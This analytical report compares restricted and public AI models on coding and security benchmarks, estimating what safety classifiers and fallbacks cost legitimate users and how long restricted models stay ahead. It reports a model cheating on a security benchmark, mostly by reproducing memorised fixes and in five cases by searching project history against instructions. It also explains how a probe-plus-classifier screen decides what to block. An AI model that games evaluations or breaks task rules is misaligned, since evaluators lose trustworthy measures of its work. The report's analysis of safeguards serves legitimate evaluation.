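The score also depends on how the tester counts the fallback's answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an independent evaluation, gives the model 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Opus models answer blocked requests, and 79.03% when every task that needed a fallback counts as a failure. The model needed a fallback on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the scores imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded. The higher score is closer to what customers get if their product has a fallback.

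The safeguards can also block a whole category of engineering work. In ProgramBench, a model gets a working program and its documentation but not its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. A company that had lost the source code of an old system might need this. Fable 5's security classifiers block the task, presumably because attackers also take programs apart to see how they work. Anthropic therefore published scores only for Mythos 5 (84% to 93%, depending on how long it could work) and Opus 4.8 (79% to 88%). A Fable customer who needed this work done would have had to use an older model or apply for vetted access.

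Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the gap in ordinary programming is probably smaller now. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so the restricted model's results in these comparisons come from Anthropic.

OpenAI's two tiers could differ more in programming, because GPT-6 Cyber received training that the public GPT-6 Astra did not. That training might have made GPT-6 Cyber better at ordinary engineering or slightly worse. The November comparison includes a programming score for Astra but not for GPT-6 Cyber.

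### Differences among public models

For most programmers, the choice of public model now matters more than access to a restricted one. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 trails Mythos 5.2 by less than a point but leads Opus 5.5, another public Anthropic model, by almost 16. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores for the leading public models:

| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
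|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers could accept a model's change without editing it. A change must pass hidden tests and is then graded on code quality. It fails if it touches any file outside the task, even when the extra edit is useful.

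This rule can lower a model's score at higher effort settings. On version 1.1 of the test, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings it kept getting better at the task itself, but it also made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file.

The November comparison used different effort settings for different models. Fable 5.2's FrontierCode score comes from its second-highest setting and Gemini 4 Carbon's from medium, while Opus 5.5 and Astra ran at their highest. If Opus 5.5 also makes unrequested changes at high effort, it might have scored closer to Fable 5.2 at a lower setting. Fable 5.2's lead is only 3.6 points, or about five tasks if version 2.0 has 150 tasks like the original. The lead is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at programming.

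FrontierSWE v2, from the company Proximal, tests much longer work. Its 34 projects, such as translating a physics program from Fortran into Rust, can each take a model close to 20 hours. Each project gets a score between 0 and 1, so Fable 5.2's 69.9% is its average score, not the share of projects it completed. Its lead over Astra equals the full score for about one and a half projects. Astra comes second on this test but third on FrontierCode, so the best alternative to Fable 5.2 may depend on the length of the job.

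Anthropic published all of these figures, and it generally takes its competitors' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, runs its own test with tasks typical of its users' work. On that test, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4%, Opus 5 70.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 67.2%, each at its highest effort.

These gaps are small enough that cost matters more. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, slightly better than Sol's result at $5.69. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and using Fable 5.2 for harder, open-ended work. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Anthropic also suggests combining them, with Opus 5.5 doing the work and Fable 5.2 advising on the difficult parts.

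### Long projects and many agents

A small gap on short tasks can become a large one on a long project. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and one mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the project about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes it about 36% of the time.

Mistakes do less damage in real projects, because a model can test its work and fix them. A model that is better at noticing its own mistakes could therefore be far ahead on long projects even if it were no better at individual steps. Short tests would miss this advantage, which is a good reason to run tests such as FrontierSWE despite their cost.

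Companies' accounts of long projects are harder to interpret. In June, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in one day. According to Anthropic, the work would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This suggests that the model was very useful, but a comparison with people does not show how Fable 5 compares with Opus 4.8, which might have needed two days or might have failed.

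The number of agents also affects scores. An agent here is one running copy of a model with its own tools, and several can divide up a project. In Anthropic's tests on ProgramBench, teams of five Mythos 5 agents scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent and reached a 60% score 3.2 times as fast, but used more tokens. One Mythos 5 agent scored about 5 points higher than one Opus 4.8 agent. Adding four agents therefore helped more than switching from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and anyone comparing a team with a single agent could easily mistake one effect for the other.

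Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days while they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has disk, keyboard and network drivers, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

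This is strong evidence that Fable 5.2 can sustain work on a large project for days, since an operating system won't start unless many parts work together. It is also evidence about the public tier, because any paying customer can use the model, though probably few could afford to run 1,000 agents for eight days.

But the demonstration doesn't measure a gap, because no other model attempted the same project with the same number of agents. It also doesn't show how reliable Fable 5.2 is. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 100%, and a company is more likely to publicise a project that worked. A working prototype doesn't show that the code is secure or easy to maintain, either. The source code of several operating systems is freely available online, so the model may have had more to draw on than it would for a company's private software.

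A task that two models have completed is more informative. Mediasat also reports that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude took 11 days, almost nine times as long. The computer's check leaves little doubt that both succeeded. However, this comparison is between generations of Claude, and some of the speed-up may come from a better harness or more agents.

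Sometimes most of an impressive result has little to do with the model. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 helped translate a software service from Python into Rust, and that the new version started about 26 times faster. Rust programs usually start faster than Python programs, so a weaker model that translated the service correctly might have achieved much the same speed.

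### Writing secure code

A model that is good at attacking software isn't necessarily good at writing secure software. Anthropic's security tests mostly measure whether a model can find one way in. To write secure software, a model has to close every way in without breaking what the program is supposed to do, often in code where nobody has pointed out a danger.

In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) tested the model the day after its release. He works for Endor Labs, which sells software security products and so has some interest in showing that AI-written code is unsafe. The benchmark has 200 tasks, each built around a real vulnerability in an open-source project. One set of tests checks whether the model's code works, and another checks whether it is free of the vulnerability.

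Fable 5 passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks and the security tests on 19.0%, which put it in the middle of Endor's leaderboard. About two thirds of its working solutions failed on security. But it solved four tasks that no earlier combination of model and harness had solved. In one, a web server's error page repeated the address a visitor requested, so an attacker could hide a script in the address. Fable 5 removed the address from the error messages and wrote the details to the server's private log.

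The safeguards don't seem to explain the low score. Compagna inspected the conversations and found no refusals or blocked requests in any of the 200 tasks. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the model tested, so it would presumably have scored about the same, and vetted access wouldn't have made the code more secure.

The time limit explains only part of the result. Fifteen attempts ran past 40 minutes, more than for any other combination Endor had tested, and two of those still passed the security tests. If the other 13 had also passed, the security score would have risen by about 7 points, to roughly 26%.

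Memorized fixes probably helped Fable 5. Compagna found 38 cases of cheating, and in 33 the model had reproduced the original fix from its training data. In one of those 33, it wrote 34 lines that matched the original character for character, including the comments. In the remaining five cases, it found the answer in leftover files or in the project's history, even though the instructions forbade searching the history.

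It isn't clear how much these cases affect the headline scores. Endor calculates "fair metrics", which leave out the cheating cases and the tasks whose security tests reject almost any fix except the original one. The 59.8% is probably one of these adjusted figures, because no whole number of successes out of 200 tasks gives that percentage. Some of the remaining tests may still be too strict, in which case the score understates how secure Fable 5's code was.

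Even so, the score is low for a model whose weights produced Anthropic's best results at the time on several attack tests. The score comes from one harness with a short time limit, and Fable 5.2 may well do better. But a team that used Fable 5 to write software in June would still have needed to check the code for flaws, and the public version of the model would have blocked some of that checking.

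## Measuring what safeguards take away from public users

A team that wrote a web service with Fable 5.2 might next ask the model to look for flaws in the service, prove that the worst one is exploitable, and fix it. The public model would usually look for the flaws and fix the worst one, but it probably wouldn't write the exploit because, according to Help Net Security, its classifiers block exploit generation and penetration testing.

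### How a request gets blocked

Anthropic screens security requests in two stages. A probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while working on an answer, and flags anything that looks related to security. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversation, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block. Presumably the probe goes first because running a second language model on every request would cost too much.

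The classifiers block only some security work. In June, Fable 5's classifiers covered offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and moving between machines inside a network (The Hacker News, 2026). Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has let the public model look for flaws in source code. It still blocks the model from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software, because attackers often have only the compiled version to work from.

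When the classifiers block a security request in most of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic says customers who connect their own software to Fable 5.2 have to set up this fallback themselves. OpenAI says it may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement.

### What a block costs the user

If a fallback answers, the user loses only the difference between the two models. Suppose the stronger model would succeed at 80% of a team's security tasks and the fallback at 40%. If 30 of every 100 tasks go to the fallback, the team loses 12 successes (30 × 0.4). If another 10 tasks get no answer, it loses 8 more (10 × 0.8). The safeguards have blocked 40 tasks, but the loss is 20. In general:

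loss = n × a + f × (a − b)

Here n is the share of tasks that get no answer, f is the share that the fallback answers, a is the stronger model's success rate, and b is the fallback's. Both rates should come from the blocked tasks, because those may be harder or easier than the rest.

In Vals AI's test of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the fallback answered on 23 of the 267 tasks and succeeded on 16, or about 70%. Fable 5.1 succeeded on about 86% of the others. If Fable 5.1 would have done equally well on those 23, the blocks lowered the overall score by about 1.5 points, and would have lowered it by about 7 points without the fallback.

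The fallback is much further behind on security work. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on every security test in Anthropic's system card, so Anthropic concluded that the public model would do about as well as Opus 4.8 and published no separate scores for it. Each Mythos model's lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore a rough estimate of what a public user loses. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench in June.

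| | CyScenarioBench | Lead over Opus 4.8 in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% | 20.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 45.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 59.7 |

If the tasks stayed similar, the loss on a blocked task of this kind roughly tripled between June and November. The Mythos models improved, while the fallback for security requests remained Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 completed about a sixth of the attacks on CyScenarioBench, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) slightly overstated its weakness in reporting that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But a fallback model has to be fairly weak to limit misuse. On the Firefox 147 test, Opus 5 wrote a full exploit in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5.1 in 245. If blocked requests had gone to Opus 5 without safeguards, legitimate users would have lost less, but attackers would have succeeded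 about half as often as with Mythos 5.1.

In June, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were close on general work. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with its fallback on, scored four points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. A mistaken block during ordinary programming therefore probably made little difference then, but it probably matters more now that Fable has improved.

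The safeguards may also take away much less of the ability to find flaws than of the ability to exploit them. The four security tests in the Fable 5.1 system card all give credit for exploits or steps towards them. A public user who only wants to find flaws in source code may get most of the Mythos model's ability. A score for Fable 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery would test this.

### One blocked step in a long task

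An agent sends many requests during a single task, and any of them can trigger a block. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless requests, a conversation with 10 requests has about a 2% chance of at least one block, while an agent task with 300 requests has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). These figures assume that blocks are independent. They would probably cluster on certain subjects, so fewer tasks would be affected, but some of those would be blocked repeatedly.

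A single blocked request can ruin the whole task. If the agent's software has no fallback model, the agent may stop. If there is a fallback, a weaker model has to take over a half-finished job, and later steps may build on its mistakes. The team with the web service would also lack the exploit at two steps, proving that the flaw exists and checking the repair.

For agents, the whole task is a better unit of measurement than the request, because one block in 300 requests can make the task fail. The low rate of fallbacks that Anthropic found in early Fable 5 sessions is therefore a poor guide to long technical work such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the safeguards interrupted about a fifth of attempts.

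### How to measure the loss

The test needs a set of requests that people label before running any model on them. Some should be harmless security work, such as reviewing code or reading the logs after a break-in. Others should be dual-use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders, and some should be requests that the developer prohibits for everyone. The set also needs plenty of ordinary engineering requests to measure how often the safeguards interfere with people who aren't doing security work.

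At least two security professionals should label each request independently. Requests they disagree on are better reported separately, because the classifier can't be clearly right or wrong about them.

The tester then runs the whole set in each tier, with the same wording, harness and budget, ideally both in the developer's app and through a programmer's own software, because the fallback can differ. The tester also has to record which model answered, because choosing Fable 5.2 from the menu doesn't guarantee that it wrote every answer, as Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*.

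Each attempt should go into one of these categories:

| Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A classifier blocked the request and nothing answered | Safeguards |
| The model declined | Safeguards, through trained refusals |
| The fallback answered, with success or failure recorded | Safeguards, partly offset by the fallback |
| The chosen model tried and failed | The model's ability |
| The chosen model succeeded | The model's ability |

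A single failure rate would combine all of these. The restricted tier's results on the same requests show which blocked tasks a stronger model could have completed. Without them, a tester might count a block as a loss even though the model would have failed anyway.

Detecting rare mistakes takes a large sample. If a classifier blocks none of 300 ordinary requests, its true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.2%, which would matter for a long task, takes about 1,500 ordinary requests without a block.

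### How often OpenAI's models refuse

OpenAI published one of the few comparisons in which both tiers received the same requests. Its August test measured how often models would carry out advanced security work. The requests covered exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack, and ways to bypass a login or gain extra rights on a machine. One asked for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome cookies without the system's usual permission prompts. A thief would want such a program, and a company testing its own defences might too.

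| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue, the middle level of access, gives approved defenders Sol without its outer screening. Daybreak Red gives them the security-trained models (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

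The Next Web argues that these figures measure compliance rather than intelligence. This is mostly right, because OpenAI says the test measures how often a model responds. A completed request isn't necessarily a working exploit, so the 95.0% can't be compared with success rates on ExploitGym or ExploitBench.

OpenAI built the test to show how much less its restricted model refuses, so it concentrated on requests that Sol was likely to refuse. The 1.5% is therefore not the share of all security work that Sol will do. Sol would presumably complete far more than 1.5% of the code review, malware analysis and incident response for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue. OpenAI didn't say how many requests the test contained or how many of them a defender would consider routine.

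Removing the outer screening raised Sol's score by only half a point, but on ExploitGym it had taken GPT-5.5 from no progress to 120 exploits. The middle level of access can therefore restore much of a model's ability on one set of tasks and almost none on another. ExploitGym is an exercise in an isolated environment, which may have made GPT-5.5 less likely to refuse. The two results also come from different models.

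Users of restricted models also get refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two in five of the August requests, including the one for the Mac program, even though OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive. The newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, seems to refuse much less. NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports that it carried out 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of requests for authorised attack exercises, so its users lose very little to refusals if these figures are right.

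RemoteExploitBench shows the largest gap of any published test. According to IT-Administrator, models have to exploit known flaws in a controlled environment running widely used server software, including GitLab, Jenkins and PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

The test is small, however. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it couldn't get an exploit to work remotely. Its score was 95%, which implies about 20 tasks. Its 19 successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 76% to 99%, and Astra's 20 refusals are consistent with it accepting up to about one in six similar tasks.

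The 95-point gap also doesn't measure Astra's ability, because Astra never tried the tasks. It may have refused because the target was on another machine, since OpenAI's middle level of access in May already excluded running exploits against live outside systems.

### Wrongful blocks

Axios reported in August that defenders have complained about refusals from several developers' models. Some complaints concern plainly defensive work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Incident response mostly starts after an attack, so blocking it does little to stop attackers.

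The safeguards may also have made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers. The model returned from its brief suspension with stricter filters. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that these also flagged legitimate debugging, and that Fable 5's score on one engineering benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June. The largest drop was in observability, which means using logs and measurements to work out what a running system is doing. A classifier could plausibly mistake this for a security investigation. But a change in the benchmark's setup could also have reduced the score, so the lower score is only weak evidence that the filters were responsible.

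Safeguards can still block defensive requests. Le Goff describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 passed a request for a hardening plan (a list of ways to make an application harder to attack) to Opus 4.8. This single case doesn't show how often such blocks happen.

The number of wrongful blocks also depends on how "wrongful" is defined. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. Suppose a hospital's security team wants to check a compiled program for vulnerabilities, and the program's maker won't share the source code. Fable 5.2 would probably block the search, and the hospital would lose the help, but the block wouldn't count as a false positive under Anthropic's definition. Evaluators should therefore report wrongful blocks both by the developer's rules and by the judgement of the people who labelled the requests.

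### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Anthropic measured the 55% fall in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early testing across its chat app, its programming tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were for security or biology, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for security, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

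Security blocks fell by 60%, but users' total loss from them probably fell by less, because the gap to the fallback model on CyScenarioBench grew by about a third, from 45.1 to 59.7 points. If the blocked requests were similar to that test, the total loss fell by roughly 47% (1 − 0.4 × 1.32).

Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the safeguards still stop prohibited ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 security requests are prohibited, and the classifier catches 99 of those but also blocks 5% of the 9,900 legitimate requests, or 495. Of the 594 requests it blocks, five out of six are legitimate.

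A 55% fall would leave about 267 blocks, but that total alone wouldn't show whether the classifier had improved. It would be a large improvement if the blocks were the same 99 prohibited requests and only 168 legitimate ones. If they were 20 prohibited requests and 247 legitimate ones, the classifier would have become much worse at its main task of blocking prohibited requests.

Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the company's classifiers got the highest possible score when tested on examples of harmful requests, including both prohibited requests and the dual-use requests it blocks for the public. Anthropic describes breaking its safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

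This is reasonable evidence that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught the obvious cases, but weaker evidence about Fable 5.2. Because Fable 5.1's classifiers already got the highest possible score, the test can reveal a large decline but not a difference on harder examples. The developer also chose the examples and ran the test. An outside tester could run a new set of prohibited requests on both versions and publish the share each one stopped.

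Some of the fall may also come from a change in what Anthropic permits. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5.1's safeguards more likely to trigger than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 was more capable. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2's security safeguards are similar to Opus 5.5's. Anthropic may therefore have accepted a smaller safety margin as well as making the classifiers more accurate. If so, part of the 60% doesn't measure accuracy.

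OpenAI tested the Daybreak Red models in its restricted tier on a mock power plant and then strengthened its safeguards for critical infrastructure. IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI deliberately doesn't aim for these safeguards to block 100% of the requests they target, because this would hold up legitimate security work.

### The complaint about Daybreak Blue

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* attributes this complaint to reporting by TechCrunch.

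RemoteExploitBench gives the complaint some support, because a model that refuses every task is less useful for those tasks than a much weaker model that tries them. Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, but they lose the advantage that a stronger model would have given them. That loss depends on how much of their work Daybreak Blue refuses, and it may be small for code review and incident response.

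Adding an altered open-weight model to the labelled test would help show how much Blue's refusals hinder attackers. If the altered model completed 5% of the dual-use tasks that Blue refuses, the refusals would still be withholding something that attackers largely lack, whereas at 60% they would mostly be inconveniencing defenders.

OpenAI has responded to refusals in the middle tier by offering another tier. In August it acknowledged that its outer screening can block legitimate defensive work, and that even without that screening Sol still refuses some requests, such as penetration tests of live systems. It said it had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to address this, and that teams doing exploit development or authorised attacks could apply for Daybreak Red.

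This is a good answer for teams that OpenAI approves for Red, but it doesn't help defenders who remain on Blue. In November, even some approved Red teams had to wait for GPT-6 Cyber.

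## Estimating how long a restricted model stays ahead

A security team that can't get a restricted model could wait for an equally capable public one. Attackers can wait too, but not necessarily for the same model. The length of a lead therefore depends on what ends it. It helps to imagine four clocks that all start on the restricted model's release date and stop when:

- the same developer sells equal ability to the public
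- a rival developer sells equal ability to the public
- an open-weight model matches the restricted one
- attackers use ability of this level against real targets

A restricted model's lead can be measured against the developer's own public models, rivals' public models, open-weight models or attackers' capabilities, and these do not have to catch up in that order. The developer already has the model and can make its capabilities public by loosening its safeguards, while a rival has to train its own model and may then restrict it too. An open-weight model's safeguards hardly matter, because anyone can remove them. Attackers could catch up first if someone stole the weights or bypassed a public model's safeguards. They could also remain behind long after an open-weight model catches up, because an attack takes more than a model.

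None of the clocks includes the time when only the developer has the model. thezvi points out that METR's recent estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research refers to an internal model newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2. The two models are reasonably close in ability, but Anthropic's staff still seem to have a slightly better model than even its vetted customers.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

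Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's lead by combining about fifteen security tests into one score, the Cyber-ECI. The method is a modified version of the one behind its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test at the same time. In the general index, a model with ability C has this expected score on a test with difficulty D:

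1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests have enough other models in common.

Epoch AI then compared the models with a straight-line trend that starts in early 2025. A model's lead over the trend, in months, is:

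(model's score − trend's score on the model's release date) / (trend's rise per month)

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If the trend continued at its past pace, it would reach Mythos Preview's score in about November 2026, with the interval giving a range of July 2026 to May 2027.

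Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is well above zero, which is good evidence that the model was an unusually large step forward in exploit development. The two models' intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't mean the models might be equal. An error in the trend line would shift both figures in the same direction, so the difference between them may be more certain than either one.

However, the 7 months measure the distance to a line, not any of the four clocks. A rival that is also above the line needs less time to catch up. GPT-5.5 was only about 4 months of progress behind Mythos Preview.

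Most of the index's tests measure exploitation, so it provides little evidence of how well models find flaws. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract test. Anthropic ran its own models on all of these except AISI's networks. Epoch AI guessed what share of ExploitGym tasks can be solved, but the guess hardly affected its results.

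### When the same developer catches up

For ordinary programming, the first clock ran for 63 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic has since released every Mythos model together with its Fable counterpart, so the first clock has stopped almost immediately for work that doesn't trigger the safeguards.

In early December, almost eight months after Mythos Preview appeared, public models still had not closed the gap in exploit development. When Anthropic ran its security tests on Fable 5 with the fallback switched off, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. Fable 5.2 still blocks this work.

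Searching source code for flaws is somewhere in between. Anthropic has allowed its public model to do this since Fable 5.1, which came out 147 days after Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so it probably finds at least as many flaws as Mythos Preview did, although no published score for Fable 5.1 confirms this.

Some customers already have access to the restricted model. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the vetting programme for security teams. This gives them much of the model's ability to find flaws, but only through that product.

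The restricted line can also fall behind the public one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after the restricted Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports these scores:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Opus 5.5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 5.9 |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding published flaws) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 3.0 |

Opus 5.5's weights were therefore probably better for security work than Mythos 5.1's. The 5.9-point lead on CyScenarioBench looks larger but may be less certain, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs. Each model would need about 500 independent runs for the 95% interval around that lead to exclude zero. But Opus 5.5 did better on both tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

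If the scores are right, restricting Mythos 5.1 alone withheld little capability after three weeks, because anyone who stole the weights of Opus 5.5 or bypassed its safeguards would have had a model at least as capable. By then, the safeguards on Opus 5.5 provided most of the protection that the restriction on Mythos 5.1 had provided before.

But the scores don't show that a paying customer could do more with Opus 5.5 than a vetted one could with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic switched the safeguards off for these two tests and published no scores with them on. With the safeguards on, Opus 5.5 might be nearly as good at finding flaws but far worse at complete attacks. The first clock for Mythos 5.1 stopped after 21 days if it compares the models without safeguards, but if it measures what the public can use, it was probably still running in December for complete attacks.

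### When a rival catches up

A rival matched part of Mythos Preview's performance within weeks. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 was still well behind at exploit development on both ExploitBench and the cyber index.

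The next restricted model, Mythos 5, had been out for two weeks when Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed it on key benchmarks. On CyberGym, at least, the lead was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5-Cyber was also restricted, so it gave vetted defenders a second supplier but did not end Mythos 5's lead over public models.

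By the summer, Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench were no longer exceptional. In May, it could exploit 18 to 21 of the 41 Chrome flaws to run its own code, and no other model had managed more than two. TechInformed reports that in a later assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, the strongest comparison models managed 20 on average. Some of these may have been Anthropic's own models, so the figure is only modest evidence that OpenAI or Google had caught up. Their catching up by then would be consistent with the cyber index, on which GPT-5.5 was about four months behind.

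Even if a rival has caught up with the restricted model, its public customers may not benefit. OpenAI's public models refuse most exploit work, so how long the public waits for comparable help with that work depends on OpenAI's safeguards as much as on its progress.

### When an open-weight model catches up

One way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to find a closed model with about the same score and count the months between the two release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with 70 short security tasks and with its simulated networks. CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June.

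Two later estimates cover its successor, GLM-5.3. One, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cyber index. The other comes from Anthropic's own tests, which *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes. The lag in the last row of the table runs from Mythos Preview's release to the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

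| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed models at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, security | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 |
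| Fasano and colleagues, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Just under 5 |

AISI's overall estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. The estimate leaves out AISI's least favourable result, from a simulated company network, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at security work, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its results from short tasks, because it has fewer networks.

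It isn't clear whether open-weight models are further behind in security than in other work. Epoch AI puts their average lag on its general index at four months since January 2026 (its earlier estimate was three), which is shorter than the 6 to 7 months on its cyber index. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was closer to the leading models in security than overall. The general figure is an average over several models, while the cyber figure and CAISI's finding each describe one, so the difference may come from the choice of model.

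These lags also cover only closed models that an open-weight model has already matched. In July, Mythos Preview was three months old and no open-weight model had matched it, so AISI's estimate excluded its lead, however long it lasts. For example, if two leads ended after 2 and 4 months and a third is still running after 9, the finished leads average 3 months, but all three will average at least 5.

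Mythos Preview was also unusually far ahead of the trend when it came out. If open-weight models trail the trend by 4 months and Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of it, they should match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release, in March 2027. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's lead should last about 7 months.

GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up much sooner, at least on one test. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of checks with vetted security partners.

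In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from a lead of 6 percentage points for Mythos Preview to a lead of 3 for GLM-5.3. The true interval is probably wider, because the attempts covered the same few dozen flaws.

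Mythos Preview's success rate was 14% in the September test, but its May results without reminders suggested a rate of nearly 30%, so something about the September test was harder. If Anthropic used a smaller budget in September, that might have hidden part of Mythos Preview's lead, because on ExploitGym it kept solving new tasks long after Opus 4.6 had stopped.

The result is fairly credible, because Anthropic has no obvious incentive to find that a competitor's cheaper model nearly matched its own. It does have some incentive to describe open-weight models as dangerous, since it sells closed ones.

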